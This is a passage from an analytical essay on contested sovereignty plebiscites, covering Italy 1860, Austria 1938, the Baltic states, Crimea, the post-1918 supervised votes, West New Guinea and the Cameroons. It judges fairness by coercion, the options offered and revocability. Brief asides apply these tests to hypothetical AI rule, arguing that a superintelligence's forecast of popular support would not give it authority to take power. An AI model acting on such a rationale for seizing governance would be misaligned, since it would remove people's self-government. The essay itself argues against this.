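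The war is a stronger reason to doubt the 1860 plebiscite in southern Italy. Francis II still had an army in the field north of Naples, and 243 of about 1,800 communes either did not vote or sent in their results too late. *Il voto del Sud al plebiscito del 1860* (Sardo, 2025) reviews a recent volume by 23 historians that calls the vote a "plebiscite of war". Sardo reports that 3,289 civilians and 7,761 soldiers voted in the town of Caserta, so soldiers cast about 70 percent of the ballots there. Fruci counts 86 deaths in nine of the worst clashes around polling day. At San Giovanni Rotondo, in Apulia, former Bourbon soldiers and townspeople smashed the ballot urns, took 22 supporters of unification prisoner and killed them. The authorities later shot ten of the rebels.

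The nearby town of San Marco in Lamis also rebelled and voted a week late. Its liberal mayor described men pouring into the streets with a Yes on their hats. He said they had "so abhorred" that Yes, and that saying it in time would have spared the town its terror. He took the display to mean they had accepted peace. Fruci reads such late votes as rituals of reconciliation, and in some towns they may have been, but a conquered town that wanted no more killing would have behaved the same way.

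Within months much of the southern countryside was in revolt. Former soldiers, peasants and outlaws fought the new state for most of the 1860s, and the government, which called them brigands, sent around 100,000 troops and killed several thousand people. In August 1861 soldiers burned the town of Pontelandolfo in reprisal for an ambush. That month the Piedmontese statesman Massimo d'Azeglio remarked that sixty battalions did not seem to be enough to hold Naples, even though the government had won 99 percent of the vote. Risorgimento Firenze's *I moderati oltranzisti che piegarono il Sud*, a review of a book by the historian Salvatore Lupo, calls the South's unanimity only apparent.

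Taxes, conscription and quarrels over land drove many of the rebels, so the revolt does not prove that the plebiscite was false. A man could have wanted to join Italy in 1860 and hated its government two years later. But he had no later vote to reverse his choice, so the transfer fails the test of revocability even if the plebiscite reflected what people wanted at the time.

Komáromi concedes that officials often violated the secrecy of the ballot, that armies occupied the territories and that women could not vote, but he still calls the plebiscites clear expressions of the popular will. He adds that they weren't needed to find out what Italians felt about their princes, but that they put the principle of popular consent into practice and made it awkward for foreign powers to intervene. His verdict on the popular will seems right for Tuscany, since elected assemblies had reached the same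 decision months earlier and voters had a recognisable alternative. In the South, there is good evidence that the towns and the educated classes wanted union and that most other people went along with it, so support was well below 99 percent.

### Austria, 1938

Austria nearly had a vote before it lost its independence. On 9 March 1938 Chancellor Kurt Schuschnigg, under heavy pressure from Hitler, announced a plebiscite for 13 March on keeping Austria free and independent. The vote would not have been fair. Schuschnigg ran a dictatorship, gave four days' notice, set the voting age at 24, which excluded many young Nazis, and planned to supply only Yes ballots. Hitler threatened to invade, and Schuschnigg cancelled the vote and resigned. German troops crossed the border on 12 March anyway, and the next day a new law made Austria part of the German Reich.

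The Nazis then held a vote of their own on 10 April. German History in Documents and Images gives the text of the ballot, which asked voters for a single answer to two questions: whether they agreed with the reunification of 13 March and whether they voted for Hitler's party list. The ballot had a large circle for Yes and a smaller one for No. Officials reported 4,453,912 votes in favour (99.73 percent) and 11,929 against, on a turnout of 99.71 percent, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

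*The Plebiscite*, from the Austrian resistance archive DÖW, estimates that the Nazi regime barred between 300,000 and 400,000 citizens from voting, mainly Jews and determined opponents. The Leo Baeck Institute presents a voter's card, now in the Jewish Museum in Vienna, that explicitly excludes Jews. Roma had also lost the vote, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Commemorative ballot issued to celebrate the annexation of Austria by Nazi Germany*. That commemorative ballot is a souvenir postcard, with a postage stamp and postmark in place of the No circle.

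For every person who voted No, the regime had barred at least 25 others from voting. Even if all those excluded had voted No, the official Yes share would still have been above 90 percent. Excluding them was a grave wrong, but it did not by itself produce the result. Fear played a large part, since the Gestapo had arrested thousands of opponents in the weeks before the vote. So did propaganda and endorsements from people Austrians trusted, including the Catholic bishops and Karl Renner, the Social Democrat who had led the republic's first government.

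Many Austrians wanted union with Germany. In unofficial votes in 1921, long before Hitler took power, about 99 percent of voters in Tyrol and Salzburg supported it. But Hitler went to great lengths to stop Schuschnigg's plebiscite, which suggests that he thought he might lose it. Nobody knows how a free vote in March 1938 would have gone. The April vote was a sham even though a large part of the population welcomed the annexation, so sincere public support is not evidence that a plebiscite was valid.

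### The Baltic states, 1940

In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, occupied all three and installed new governments. On 14 and 15 July these governments held parliamentary elections with a single approved list of candidates, and did not ask voters about annexation. In Estonia opponents tried to stand in most districts, and the authorities disqualified all but one of them. Officials reported 93 percent support for the list in Estonia, 98 percent in Latvia and 99 percent in Lithuania.

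The Baltic candidates had not campaigned for joining the Soviet Union, and officials had denied any such plan. The new parliaments met on 21 July, declared their countries Soviet republics and asked for admission, which Moscow granted in early August. Mendez and Germann's definition of a sovereignty referendum excludes these votes because it leaves out elections to a representative body, even one whose only task is to decide on sovereignty. Unlike the Ionian islanders of 1863, who knew what their delegates were going to decide, Baltic voters gave nobody a mandate to end their independence. Latvia's constitution of 1922 also required a referendum before any such change.

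On 23 July the acting American secretary of state, Sumner Welles, condemned what he called the devious processes by which a powerful neighbour was destroying the three republics. The United States and most other Western governments refused for half a century to recognise the annexation in law, though a few, including Sweden, did. Baltic diplomats kept running legations in Washington for governments that no longer existed. Although the Soviet army stayed, non-recognition denied the Soviet Union the legal title that the votes were supposed to supply.

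### Crimea in 2014 and four more Ukrainian regions in 2022

In late February 2014, Ukraine's president fled Kyiv after mass protests there. On 27 February, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament, where deputies then installed a new regional leader and scheduled a referendum on greater autonomy for 25 May. They brought the date forward twice. The second change, on 6 March, set the vote for 16 March and also replaced the question. A year later, Vladimir Putin said he had ordered work on returning Crimea to Russia to begin on 23 February, three weeks before the vote.

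*Ukraine*, the Venice Commission's summary of its opinion on the Crimean referendum, reports that voters could choose either to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution. They could not vote to leave things as they were, which breaks the rule in the Commission's later code that a ballot with several options should include the status quo. The second option was also unclear, because Crimea had two constitutions in 1992. The May version made it a state with only treaty ties to Ukraine, while the September version made it an autonomous part of Ukraine.

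The official result in Crimea was 97 percent for Russia on a turnout of 83 percent, which would mean four in five registered voters chose to join. The Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported in 1944, made up about an eighth of the population. Their leaders called for a boycott and put turnout at about a third. Yevgeny Bobrov, a member of Putin's human rights council, visited Crimea and reported local estimates that 30 to 50 percent had voted in the region outside Sevastopol, and that 50 to 60 percent of them had chosen Russia. Those figures would mean that 15 to 30 percent of the electorate there voted to join. Nobody has been able to check either set of numbers, because no established international body observed the vote.

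The Venice Commission concluded that the Crimean referendum was unconstitutional because Ukraine's constitution required a nationwide vote to change the country's borders. It also doubted that a fair vote was possible with soldiers and paramilitaries on the streets and only ten days' notice. Russia signed a treaty of accession on 18 March. On 27 March the UN General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, that the referendum had no validity and could not change Crimea's status.

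In September 2022, seven months into its full-scale invasion, Russia held similar votes in the occupied parts of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson. Officials carried ballot boxes from door to door, often with armed men beside them. The front line ran through the regions, and much of the population had fled. The reported Yes vote ranged from 87 percent in Kherson to 99 percent in Donetsk. Putin annexed all four regions on 30 September, including the city of Zaporizhzhia, which Russia had never captured. The General Assembly condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5. In November Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson, and crowds celebrated the arrival of the Ukrainian army. In the last free vote on the subject, in December 1991, Ukrainian independence had won the support of about 90 percent of voters in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, 84 percent in Donetsk and Luhansk, and 54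 percent in Crimea.

### Whether real support can cure a forced vote

That difference makes Crimea a hard case. In April 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 91 percent of Crimeans considered the referendum free and fair, and Gallup found that 83 percent thought it reflected the views of most people there. Surveys from before the takeover had found much less support for joining Russia. In May 2013 the International Republican Institute, an American organisation, found 23 percent in favour of giving Crimea to Russia and 53 percent in favour of autonomy within Ukraine. Opinion may well have shifted after the upheaval in Kyiv. If a free vote in March 2014 would have produced a clear majority for Russia, would that make the actual vote good enough?

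One can argue that consistent support in independent surveys would make up for a flawed vote. The purpose of a referendum is to find out what people want, and if surveys keep giving the same answer, the faults in the vote did no harm. Election law often follows this reasoning. The Venice Commission's code provides for annulling a result when irregularities may have affected it, which implies that a result can stand when they did not. Treating the vote as void can also harm the inhabitants. If most Crimeans reject Ukrainian rule, returning Crimea without asking them would impose that rule on them in the name of their right to choose. And hardly anyone thinks that Tuscany should have gone back to its grand duke because the provisional government unfairly influenced the vote.

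The reply starts from the fact that consent is an act, and wanting something is not the same as consenting to it. A woman who would gladly sell her house still owns it until she sells, and a buyer who forges her signature gets no title, even if he has guessed her wishes correctly. Crimeans who went to the polls and meant their Yes could consent for themselves, and the soldiers outside made no difference to them. But they could not consent for their neighbours, whom a majority also claims to bind. In Locke's account, members of a community are bound by its majority because they have agreed to be, and it is hard to see why anyone would agree to that without a fair chance to persuade the others and outvote them. The soldiers took that chance away from the Crimean Tatars and every other opponent.

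The comparison with harmless irregularities fails for a similar reason. A court can overlook a few stray ballots when the election was otherwise free. In Crimea the defects included the date, the options, the campaign and the presence of armed men, so there was no sound vote for the surveys to confirm.

The surveys are also an uncertain guide to how people would have voted, which depends on the question and the campaign. More autonomy within Ukraine, the option with the most support in 2013, was not clearly on the ballot. The Savoyard petitioners show how easily people's preferences can change once the option they favoured is gone. Surveys taken after a takeover also miss the people who fled, and those who stayed may be in danger if they answer candidly. From May 2014, Russian law made it a crime to call publicly for Crimea's return to Ukraine.

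Finally, a rule that popular support legitimizes a takeover by force would reward invasion. Any government that believed it had supporters across the border could invade first and hold a vote afterwards, with its own officials counting the ballots. Sarah Wambaugh, the leading expert on plebiscites between the world wars, thought neutral control had to come before any vote. According to Spaces of Internationalism's *Plebiscites since the World War*, she called a vote without it "a crime against the inhabitants".

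The second set of arguments is stronger. Real support does not turn a forced vote into consent, but it does affect what should happen next. If most people in an annexed territory probably want to stay with the new state, they should have a proper vote, because simply restoring the old border would be a poor remedy. If there is no sign of such a majority, as in the four regions Russia annexed in 2022, the occupier should leave.

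The same reasoning applies to AI rule. A superintelligence could probably forecast a referendum more accurately than any polling company, but even a correct forecast would not give it authority from the people. If a reliable forecast of a Yes vote carried the same authority as the vote itself, a superintelligence could take power without holding a referendum, and people would have given up self-government without doing anything.

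A ruler who is confident of popular support can safely hold another vote under neutral supervision. In 1935 the Saar voted by about nine to one to return to Germany while an international force kept order, so a lopsided result is possible without an occupying army. Hitler never held a neutrally supervised vote in Austria, Stalin never held one in the Baltic states, and Putin has not held one in Crimea.

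## Internationally supervised plebiscites after the First World War

In 1920 and 1921, about two million people in five disputed border regions voted under foreign commissioners' supervision on which country to belong to. A sixth region, the Saar, voted in 1935. These votes are the best evidence on whether impartial administrators can ensure that votes are counted honestly, the result isn't decided in advance, and voters aren't coerced.

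The League of Nations ran only the Saar vote. The victorious Allies supervised the others through commissions, most of them set up under the peace treaties with Germany and Austria. A working paper by the United Nations Secretariat records who sat on most of the commissions and which troops they had.

| Region | Date | Supervisors | Foreign troops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig, northern zone | February 1920 | Two Britons, a Frenchman, a Norwegian and a Swede | About 3,000 British and French soldiers and sailors | 75% for Denmark |
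| Schleswig, southern zone | March 1920 | The same | The same | 80% for Germany |
| Allenstein | July 1920 | British, French, Italian and Japanese commissioners | British | 98% for Germany over Poland |
| Marienwerder | July 1920 | British, French, Italian and Japanese commissioners | Mainly Italian | 92% for Germany over Poland |
| Carinthia, southern zone | October 1920 | British, French and Italian commissioners, with one Austrian and one Yugoslav | None | 59% for Austria over Yugoslavia |
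| Upper Silesia | March 1921 | British, French and Italian commissioners | Ten French, four British and two Italian battalions | 60% for Germany over Poland |
| Sopron | December 1921 | British, French and Italian generals | Allied detachments | 65% for Hungary over Austria |
| Saar | January 1935 | League of Nations | 3,300 British, Italian, Dutch and Swedish soldiers | 91% for Germany |

Few of these supervisors were neutral. Britain, France and Italy had just defeated Germany and Austria, and France was Poland's closest ally. The United States might have balanced them, but it rejected the peace settlement and did not take its seats, which is why Britain had two seats in Schleswig.

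### How the commissions organized a vote

In the German borderlands, German troops left and an Allied commission then ran the administration until the result was known, but it could not replace every clerk and policeman. Park (2025) finds in *The Plebiscites of the Post-War Settlement, 1920–1923* that all the commissions struggled to ensure fair votes with limited resources and entrenched local administrations. In Schleswig the commissioners appointed their own police director, who recruited a local force and answered to them for keeping order and the ballot secret.

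The treaties gave the vote to women as well as men, although French women could not yet vote at home. Most eligibility rules were based on birthplace or length of residence, so people who had moved away from the region where they were born could return to vote. In the Saar, voters had to have been living there on the day Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919. That rule stopped either side from moving in supporters later, but it also excluded the Jews, socialists and communists who fled there from Hitler after 1933.

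Some regions voted in zones, and the choice of boundary could decide which country people near it would belong to before anyone voted. Denmark had asked for the Schleswig vote because Prussia had promised one in 1866 and never held it. The treaty counted the northern zone as a single block, so towns such as Tønder, where most people voted for Germany, became Danish. In Carinthia, the mainly Slovene-speaking south voted first, and the north, which included the city of Klagenfurt, would vote only if the south chose Yugoslavia.

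Voters marked or chose their ballot papers in secret, and officials counted them under the commission's supervision. Drawing a border from the results was simple where one side won a whole zone. In East Prussia, Poland received only a few communes, but drawing the border in Upper Silesia was much harder.

### Carinthia and the Slovenes who chose Austria

Yugoslav forces marched into Carinthia three times between December 1918 and June 1919, and the fighting killed 420 people. Yugoslavia controlled the southern zone at the time of the vote but still lost, whereas occupying powers won the votes they held in Rome, Austria and Crimea. Yugoslavia's defeat is good evidence that the ballot was secret and the count honest, since a side that could have punished voters or altered the total would have been unlikely to lose.

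About half of the 22,025 votes for Austria came from Slovene speakers, according to Wernitznig (2022), in *Contested Territories in the Short Twentieth Century*. If nearly all the votes for Yugoslavia also came from Slovene speakers, about two in five Slovene-speaking voters chose German-speaking Austria. They had practical reasons. Farmers sold their produce in Klagenfurt, a few miles away, while the Yugoslav markets lay across a mountain range. Austria was a republic with better welfare, and devout Catholics were wary of Yugoslavia's Orthodox dynasty. Austrian leaflets told mothers that Yugoslavia would conscript their sons. One Slav informant said that many women voted against their priests' advice and then asked them for absolution.

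During the campaign, Yugoslavia sealed off its zone, and gangs roamed the countryside at night threatening voters, especially women. The intimidation does not seem to have decided the result, but that is a lower standard than a vote free of intimidation.

Slovenes also had a promise from the provincial assembly, which undertook on 28 September 1920 to protect their language and culture. On 25 November, after they had helped Austria win the vote, the provincial governor, Arthur Lemisch, set out a plan to Germanize them through schools and churches, preferably within a generation. German nationalists treated a vote for Austria as a wish to stop being Slovene. The transfer does badly on the test of shared terms because these voters did not get the arrangement they had consented to, and they had no second vote in which to object. Disputes over bilingual place signs lasted into the twenty-first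 century.

### Upper Silesia

Upper Silesia was a coal and steel region with over two million inhabitants. Most of them spoke Polish or a local Slavic dialect, but the region had belonged to Prussia since the eighteenth century. The Allies first planned to give it to Poland, but the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, insisted on a vote because he feared that Germany would otherwise refuse to sign the treaty.

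The German and Polish governments both financed secret paramilitary forces in Upper Silesia, and Polish insurgents rose in August 1919 and again in August 1920. Yet 97.5 percent of those eligible voted on 20 March 1921. Germany won 707,393 votes and Poland 479,365. *The Upper Silesian plebiscite of 20 March 1921*, an account from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, counts 191,303 voters who had moved away and came back to vote, 95 percent of them for Germany. Without them, Germany would still have had a majority of about 53 percent.

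The border did not depend on the total vote alone. The treaty required a count by commune and asked the commissioners to recommend a line that took account of the inhabitants' wishes, geography and the economy. Almost 55 percent of communes had chosen Germany, but they were mixed in with communes that had chosen Poland. In the town of Kattowitz 85 percent voted for Germany, while in the surrounding district 56 percent voted for Poland, so no border could put both on the side they had chosen.

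The British commissioner wanted to leave most of the industrial area in Germany, and the French wanted to give far more of it to Poland. Fearing that the British proposal would prevail, Polish insurgents led by Wojciech Korfanty rose for a third time in early May and seized over half the region. German volunteers fought back. Germans accused the French troops, who made up most of the Allied force, of refusing to suppress the rising. Komáromi's *The Question of Territorial Plebiscites After the First World War* cites one moderate estimate that political violence killed 2,859 people in Upper Silesia between November 1918 and July 1922.

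The Allies could not agree on how to divide Upper Silesia and referred the question to the Council of the League of Nations. In October 1921 they adopted the Council's proposed border, which gave Poland under a third of the land, nearly half the people and more than four fifths of the heavy industry. Kattowitz went to Poland, while Schomberg, a village that had voted for Poland by nearly three to one, stayed in Germany.

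Komáromi considers the border consistent with the vote, a view with some merit because about 47 percent of resident voters had chosen Poland. But the new line also ran roughly where the two armies had stopped, so nobody can say how much the insurgents gained by fighting. The case shows the limits of supervision. The commissioners could hold an honest count in a region full of armed men, but they had no agreed rule for turning the result into a border, which gave the losing side a strong reason to fight before anyone settled on one.

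Voters also could not choose partition, or the autonomy or independence that a strong local movement wanted for the whole of Upper Silesia. Wambaugh nevertheless approved of how the League tried to "sew up the cut". Under a fifteen-year convention of 1922, Germany and Poland guaranteed minority rights and let residents cross the border freely. German resentment persisted, and Polak-Springer's *Recovered Territory* describes how Nazi propagandists later used claims to the region that the public already knew. Germany took Polish Upper Silesia by force in 1939.

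Drawing their own lesson from the earlier plebiscites, British statesmen rejected one at the Lausanne peace conference with Turkey in 1922 and 1923 and advocated compulsory population transfer instead, Park writes.

### The Saar

France wanted to annex the Saar, a coalfield on its border with Germany. President Woodrow Wilson objected, so the peacemakers gave France the mines and placed the territory under a League commission for fifteen years. The inhabitants would then choose between Germany, France and continued League rule.

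The League prepared the Saar vote more thoroughly than the Allies had prepared any of theirs. It set up a special tribunal for the plebiscite and brought in troops from four countries that had no claim to the territory. Wambaugh helped write the rules and had women's registration cards marked with red tags showing their maiden names, so that nobody could vote under both surnames. The Spectator's *Lessons of the Saar* praised the force in January 1935 as a successful trial of a new method, but noted that the troops had faced no military test.

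Saar voters cast 477,119 ballots for Germany, 46,513 for League rule and 2,214 for France, according to Time's *Foreign News*. Hitler had been in power for almost two years. His opponents in the Saar campaigned to keep League rule, while the Nazi-aligned German Front harassed them and local Catholic bishops backed Germany. Neutral soldiers could protect voters on polling day, but not from the Gestapo after the German victory that almost everyone expected. Fear probably swelled the majority, but it is hard to believe that fear produced a nine-to-one result in a secret ballot, in a territory where over 99 percent of people had called themselves German in 1910. The ballot offered no way to choose Germany without Hitler, and many of the 901 spoiled papers for Germany had "against Hitler" written on them.

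The treaty required the League only to take account of the inhabitants' wishes, so its Council could legally have decided otherwise. The Council awarded the whole territory to Germany within days. Few votes so well run have put a people under a dictatorship. Good administration before a vote does not make the transfer revocable. The Saarlanders knew who governed Germany and had a real alternative, but they could not reverse their decision after the handover.

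The defeat of the League also bears on AI rule. Outsiders had governed the Saar competently for fifteen years, and the inhabitants could not vote them out. Wambaugh thought their government had been "successful in everything except popularity with the inhabitants", and under 9 percent voted to keep it. National feeling was strong and she blamed German propaganda, so the vote does not isolate how people regard capable rulers who do not answer to them. Still, it is some evidence that good administration does not earn consent by itself.

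### What Wambaugh thought a fair vote needed

Wambaugh visited all the post-war plebiscite areas and ended her 1933 study with eighteen recommendations. Her main condition was that an international authority take real control of the area well before the vote. She also wanted neutral troops wherever the ground was hard to police, and she wanted women to have the vote. She considered Carinthia the best precedent for how to run a free vote. It had no neutral troops, but she thought this mattered little in a small district with good roads.

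Her main counterexample was Tacna and Arica, two provinces that Chile had taken from Peru. The United States tried to organize a vote there in 1925 and 1926 while Chile still governed them. Chilean officials used conscription to drive out Peruvian men, and mounted gangs terrorized those who stayed. American inspectors recorded hundreds of cases of intimidation and deportation, and their general then called off the vote. Chile and Peru divided the provinces by treaty in 1929. A supervisor with the power to cancel the vote is a safeguard that the Bonapartes' plebiscites lacked.

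Wambaugh was not a detached observer, having advised Peru in that dispute and received decorations from both Peru and Austria. Wernitznig criticizes her for relying almost uncritically on Martin Wutte, a Carinthian nationalist historian who later joined the Nazi party. Her case for neutral control does not depend on Wutte, however, and the Sopron plebiscite supports it. Hungarian irregulars had blocked the town's transfer to Austria and forced a vote as a compromise. Wambaugh reported that Hungary's supporters, including nuns, voted several times using registration papers withheld from German speakers. Allied generals were present, but they had not controlled the area long enough or firmly enough to prevent this.

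She also believed that even the most faulty plebiscites had shown fairly accurately what the inhabitants wanted, but she did not think this excused holding a vote without neutral control.

### The votes the victors refused

The Allies told Germany in June 1919 that a plebiscite was unnecessary where a population's loyalties were beyond doubt. Karch points out in *Plebiscites and Postwar Legitimacy* that the Allies allowed votes only on German and Austrian borders, and only where the outcome mattered little to the post-war order. Austria asked for votes in South Tyrol and in the German-speaking parts of Bohemia and Moravia, later known as the Sudetenland, but got none. Hungary asked for votes in the areas it was about to lose, which were home to 3.3 million ethnic Hungarians. The Allies replied that votes would not lead to borders appreciably different from those they had already drawn.

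The votes in Carinthia and Allenstein undermine that reply. Language was a poor predictor of both results, so the Allies could not have known what people elsewhere wanted without asking them. France had a better argument against a vote in Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871. Many French inhabitants had left since then and Germans had settled there, so a vote might have ratified the conquest. But Schleswig had been under Prussian rule even longer, and the treaty dealt with settlers there through voting rules based on birthplace and residence.

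In Eupen and Malmédy, which Belgium claimed from Germany, the treaty provided only a public register. Inhabitants who wanted to remain German had six months to sign it under Belgian administration, and fewer than 300 of nearly 34,000 did so. Napoleon had used the same method in 1800, but the governments that used it here were holding secret ballots elsewhere.

*Plebiscitary Borders around WW1* (Kelly 2022) reports that Johannes Mattern, who wrote a study of plebiscites at the time, concluded that the Allies' annexations without a vote did not differ in method or motive from earlier conquests. The Allies were selective about where they allowed votes. This discredits their claim to have built the peace on self-determination, but it does not make the votes they did allow less genuine. The people of northern Schleswig chose Denmark, even though the Alsatians were not consulted. The selectivity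 does show that a people's chance to consent depended on powerful states seeing little to lose by asking.

A lasting border is weak evidence of a fair vote. Defenders of these plebiscites can point to the borders in Schleswig and Carinthia, which still stand, but so does the border at Sopron, where the vote was fraudulent. *Book Review* (Rodriguez, 2024) reports the historian Martin Klatt's finding that even in Schleswig, the usual model, Germans and Danes kept challenging the result until the mid-1950s. In 1955, as West Germany joined Denmark in NATO, the two governments issued parallel declarations guaranteeing the rights of the minorities that the vote had left on each side.

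## Decolonisation votes in which the options or the voters were fixed

Supervisors can keep armed men away from the polls and count every ballot, but someone must first decide who can vote and what the options are. As the colonial empires broke up after the Second World War, governments, and sometimes the United Nations, made those decisions in ways that left voters little to decide. Several of these votes were peaceful and honestly counted, but they do poorly on the test of an open choice.

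### What Resolution 1541 requires

The UN Charter required colonial powers to report on territories that did not yet govern themselves. In 1960, the UN General Assembly voted 69 to 2, with 21 abstentions, to adopt the *Principles which should guide Members*, usually called Resolution 1541, which set the rules for when that duty ended. Under the resolution, a territory reaches full self-government by becoming independent, associating freely with an independent state, or integrating with one.

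In free association, the territory decides its own internal constitution and its people remain free to change their status later. Integration is a full merger, with stricter conditions. Both peoples must have equal citizenship and equal rights to take part in government at every level. The territory must already have reached "an advanced stage of self-government with free political institutions", so that its people can make a responsible choice. They must fully understand the change they are agreeing to and express their wishes through an impartial democratic process open to every adult. The UN may supervise the process if it thinks this necessary.

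The resolution gives people who integrate no right to leave again, which may be why it requires more of them beforehand. A people that can change its mind needs less protection against a hasty first decision. By that logic, a transfer to a ruler nobody could remove would have to meet the highest standard.

Resolution 1541 does not say that a ballot on integration must offer independence, but the Assembly had been stricter in 1956. France had asked the people of French Togoland, a territory it governed in trust for the UN, to choose between autonomy within the French Union and continued trusteeship, and over 90 percent chose autonomy. According to the historian John Saltford, in *The United Nations, West Papua and the Act of Free Choice*, the Assembly refused to recognise the result because France had left out independence.

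### Choosing the voters in West New Guinea

When Indonesia became independent in 1949, the Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea. Indonesia claimed the territory as part of the old Dutch East Indies. The Dutch replied that its Melanesian inhabitants had little in common with Indonesians, and from 1959 they set up elected regional councils and planned for independence by 1970. Indonesia, armed with weapons from the Soviet Union and several Western countries, threatened war, and President Kennedy pressed the Dutch to settle.

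Under the New York Agreement of August 1962, a UN administration ran West New Guinea for seven months and then handed it to Indonesia in May 1963. The inhabitants were to decide by the end of 1969 whether to stay with Indonesia. No Papuans took part in the negotiations. The agreement promised that every adult could take part in an act of self-determination "in accordance with international practice", with freedom of speech, movement and assembly. It did not promise a referendum, because the Dutch had agreed to drop that word in the last days of the talks. UN experts were supposed to remain and prepare the vote, but Indonesia never let them in.

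Fernando Ortiz-Sanz, a Bolivian diplomat, arrived in August 1968 as the UN Secretary-General's representative. Gabon's delegate complained that he had a staff of 16 instead of the intended 50 (UN General Assembly, *1813e séance plénière*, 1969). Ortiz-Sanz told the Indonesian government that the only method he could propose was one person, one vote. He then suggested a compromise, with direct voting in the towns and collective consultation in the interior. Indonesia rejected both proposals and chose to hold eight assemblies using *musyawarah*, a tradition of discussing a question until everyone agrees.

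The assemblies consisted of local representatives, delegates from authorized organizations and tribal chiefs. Indonesia authorized no organization that favoured independence, so no such group could send a member. UN observers watched the selection of only a fifth of the members. In Biak the Australian journalist Hugh Lunn saw plain-clothes soldiers pick representatives out of a small crowd and arrest three people holding up placards calling for a direct vote.

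The assemblies met between 14 July and 2 August 1969. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General regarding the act of self-determination in West Irian* (1969) gives them 1,026 members in all, or about one for every 800 inhabitants. They answered in public, in front of officials and troops. At Merauke, Indonesia's home affairs minister told the assembly that there was no alternative to remaining in Indonesia. Several members have since claimed that the authorities isolated them for weeks beforehand, threatened and bribed them, and made some of them rehearse speeches. According to Saltford, the general in charge reportedly warned that anyone who voted for independence would have his tongue torn out. All eight assemblies chose Indonesia without dissent.

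Ortiz-Sanz reported that the administration had exercised strict political control over the population at all times and had not fully honoured the promised freedoms. But he concluded that an act of free choice had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice", which was not the standard in the agreement. He had authority only to advise, assist and participate, whereas the American general at Tacna and Arica had been able to call off an unfair vote. Ortiz-Sanz may not have wanted more authority, since an American diplomat reported in 1968 that he thought any outcome except Indonesian rule inconceivable. Saltford also found that as early as 1963 the UN and the Dutch had privately told Indonesia they would accept as few as 800 representatives and no popular vote.

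When the UN General Assembly debated the report in November 1969, Ghana proposed giving the Papuans another chance to choose by the end of 1975. The Assembly rejected Ghana's amendments by 60 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions. It then passed a resolution taking note of the report, *Agreement between the Republic of Indonesia and the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1969), by 84 votes to none. Thirty states abstained, 24 of them African.

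### The defence of the Act of Free Choice

Indonesia argued that a direct vote was impractical in a rugged territory with poor communications and little schooling. The difficulties were real, but other governments had overcome them. Ghana's delegate noted in the UN General Assembly's *1812th plenary meeting* (1969) that the Dutch had already held elections in West New Guinea, some by "whispering vote", and that Australia was using one person, one vote in the eastern half of the same island. The delegate also asked whether Indonesians used *musyawarah* for their own national elections. Two years later Indonesia let the Papuans vote directly in a general election.

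If the Papuans really were unready to vote, Indonesia should have waited, because under Resolution 1541 a people that cannot yet make an informed choice is not ready to integrate.

India's delegate argued instead that West New Guinea was already part of a sovereign state, so the method of consultation was Indonesia's own business. This argument has some merit, because many new states insisted on keeping colonial borders for fear of endless wars over new ones. On that view, the Papuans had no more right to a vote than the people of any other Indonesian province. But Indonesia had signed an agreement to ask the Papuans whether they wanted to sever their ties, so it could not fairly treat a vote to leave as disloyal.

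Cold War concerns mattered most to the great powers. Scoop's *Sham Vote Thwarted West Papua's Self-Determination*, which summarises a study by the Dutch historian Pieter Drooglever, reports that Washington pressed the Dutch to settle because it feared Indonesia would fall under communist influence. War was also a danger in 1962. By 1969 the case for the handover was much weaker, because General Suharto had destroyed the Indonesian Communist Party and sided with the West. Yet documents published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute in Washington, show that the United States still supported the takeover despite overwhelming Papuan opposition. Even if avoiding a war could justify handing over a territory without its people's consent, it would not justify claiming that they had consented.

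### Leaving out independence in the British Cameroons

After the First World War, France and Britain divided the German colony of Kamerun. The French part became independent in January 1960. Britain governed its share, the Northern and Southern Cameroons, together with neighbouring Nigeria, and in February 1961 the UN organized a plebiscite in each territory. Voters could "achieve independence" only by joining Nigeria or the former French Cameroon. They could not choose a state of their own or keep their existing status. The Crimean ballot of 2014 was also flawed in offering no option to keep the existing status.

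The historian Joseph Nfi writes that southern politicians were divided. John Foncha's party wanted to leave Nigeria and eventually reunite with French Cameroon, while E. M. L. Endeley's wanted autonomy within Nigeria. Others disliked both ideas, including the ruler of Bafut, a southern chiefdom, who compared French Cameroon to fire and Nigeria to the deep sea.

About 70 percent of southern voters chose Cameroon, and 60 percent of northern voters chose Nigeria. Britain had favoured Nigeria and, in Nfi's view, had manoeuvred the UN into holding the plebiscite, so in the south the option preferred by the power with the most influence over the ballot lost. Leaving an option off the ballot ensures that it loses, but does not decide which of the others wins. A referendum on which of two AI systems should govern would have the same fault if voters could not choose to go on governing themselves,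 even if the contest between the two systems were fair.

Two votes in the Northern Cameroons give a rough idea of how much removing one option can matter. In November 1959 voters could choose between joining Nigeria and deciding later, and 62 percent chose to decide later. Fifteen months later, without the option to wait, 60 percent voted to join Nigeria. The comparison is loose, because women voted only the second time and Britain had reformed local government in between. Cameroon took Britain to the International Court of Justice. The United Kingdom's *Counter-Memorial*, its written reply, lists the conduct of the second plebiscite among Cameroon's complaints. In 1963 the court declined to rule on them, because the General Assembly had already ended the trusteeship and no judgment could undo that.

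Britain left out independence mainly because the Southern Cameroons seemed too poor to survive alone. Politicians argued over this at the time, and the thesis *The Economic issue in former British Southern Cameroons during the trusteeship system* links their debate to the missing third option. Many governments at the UN also disliked the prospect of Africa breaking up into tiny states. But the Gambia, with fewer than half as many people, became independent in 1965 and is still a state. And poverty was a good argument to put to the voters, who would have had to live with it. Britain was entitled to refuse to subsidize an independent Southern Cameroons, but it could have told the voters so and left the option on the ballot.

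The UN's role here gives reason to doubt that an international body will guarantee a fair question. The General Assembly had rejected the Togoland vote because independence was not an option, but less than five years later it held a vote in the British Cameroons with the same omission. Separatists in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, who have been fighting the government since 2017, still cite the fact that their grandparents were not offered independence.

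### Three ways to say Yes in Singapore

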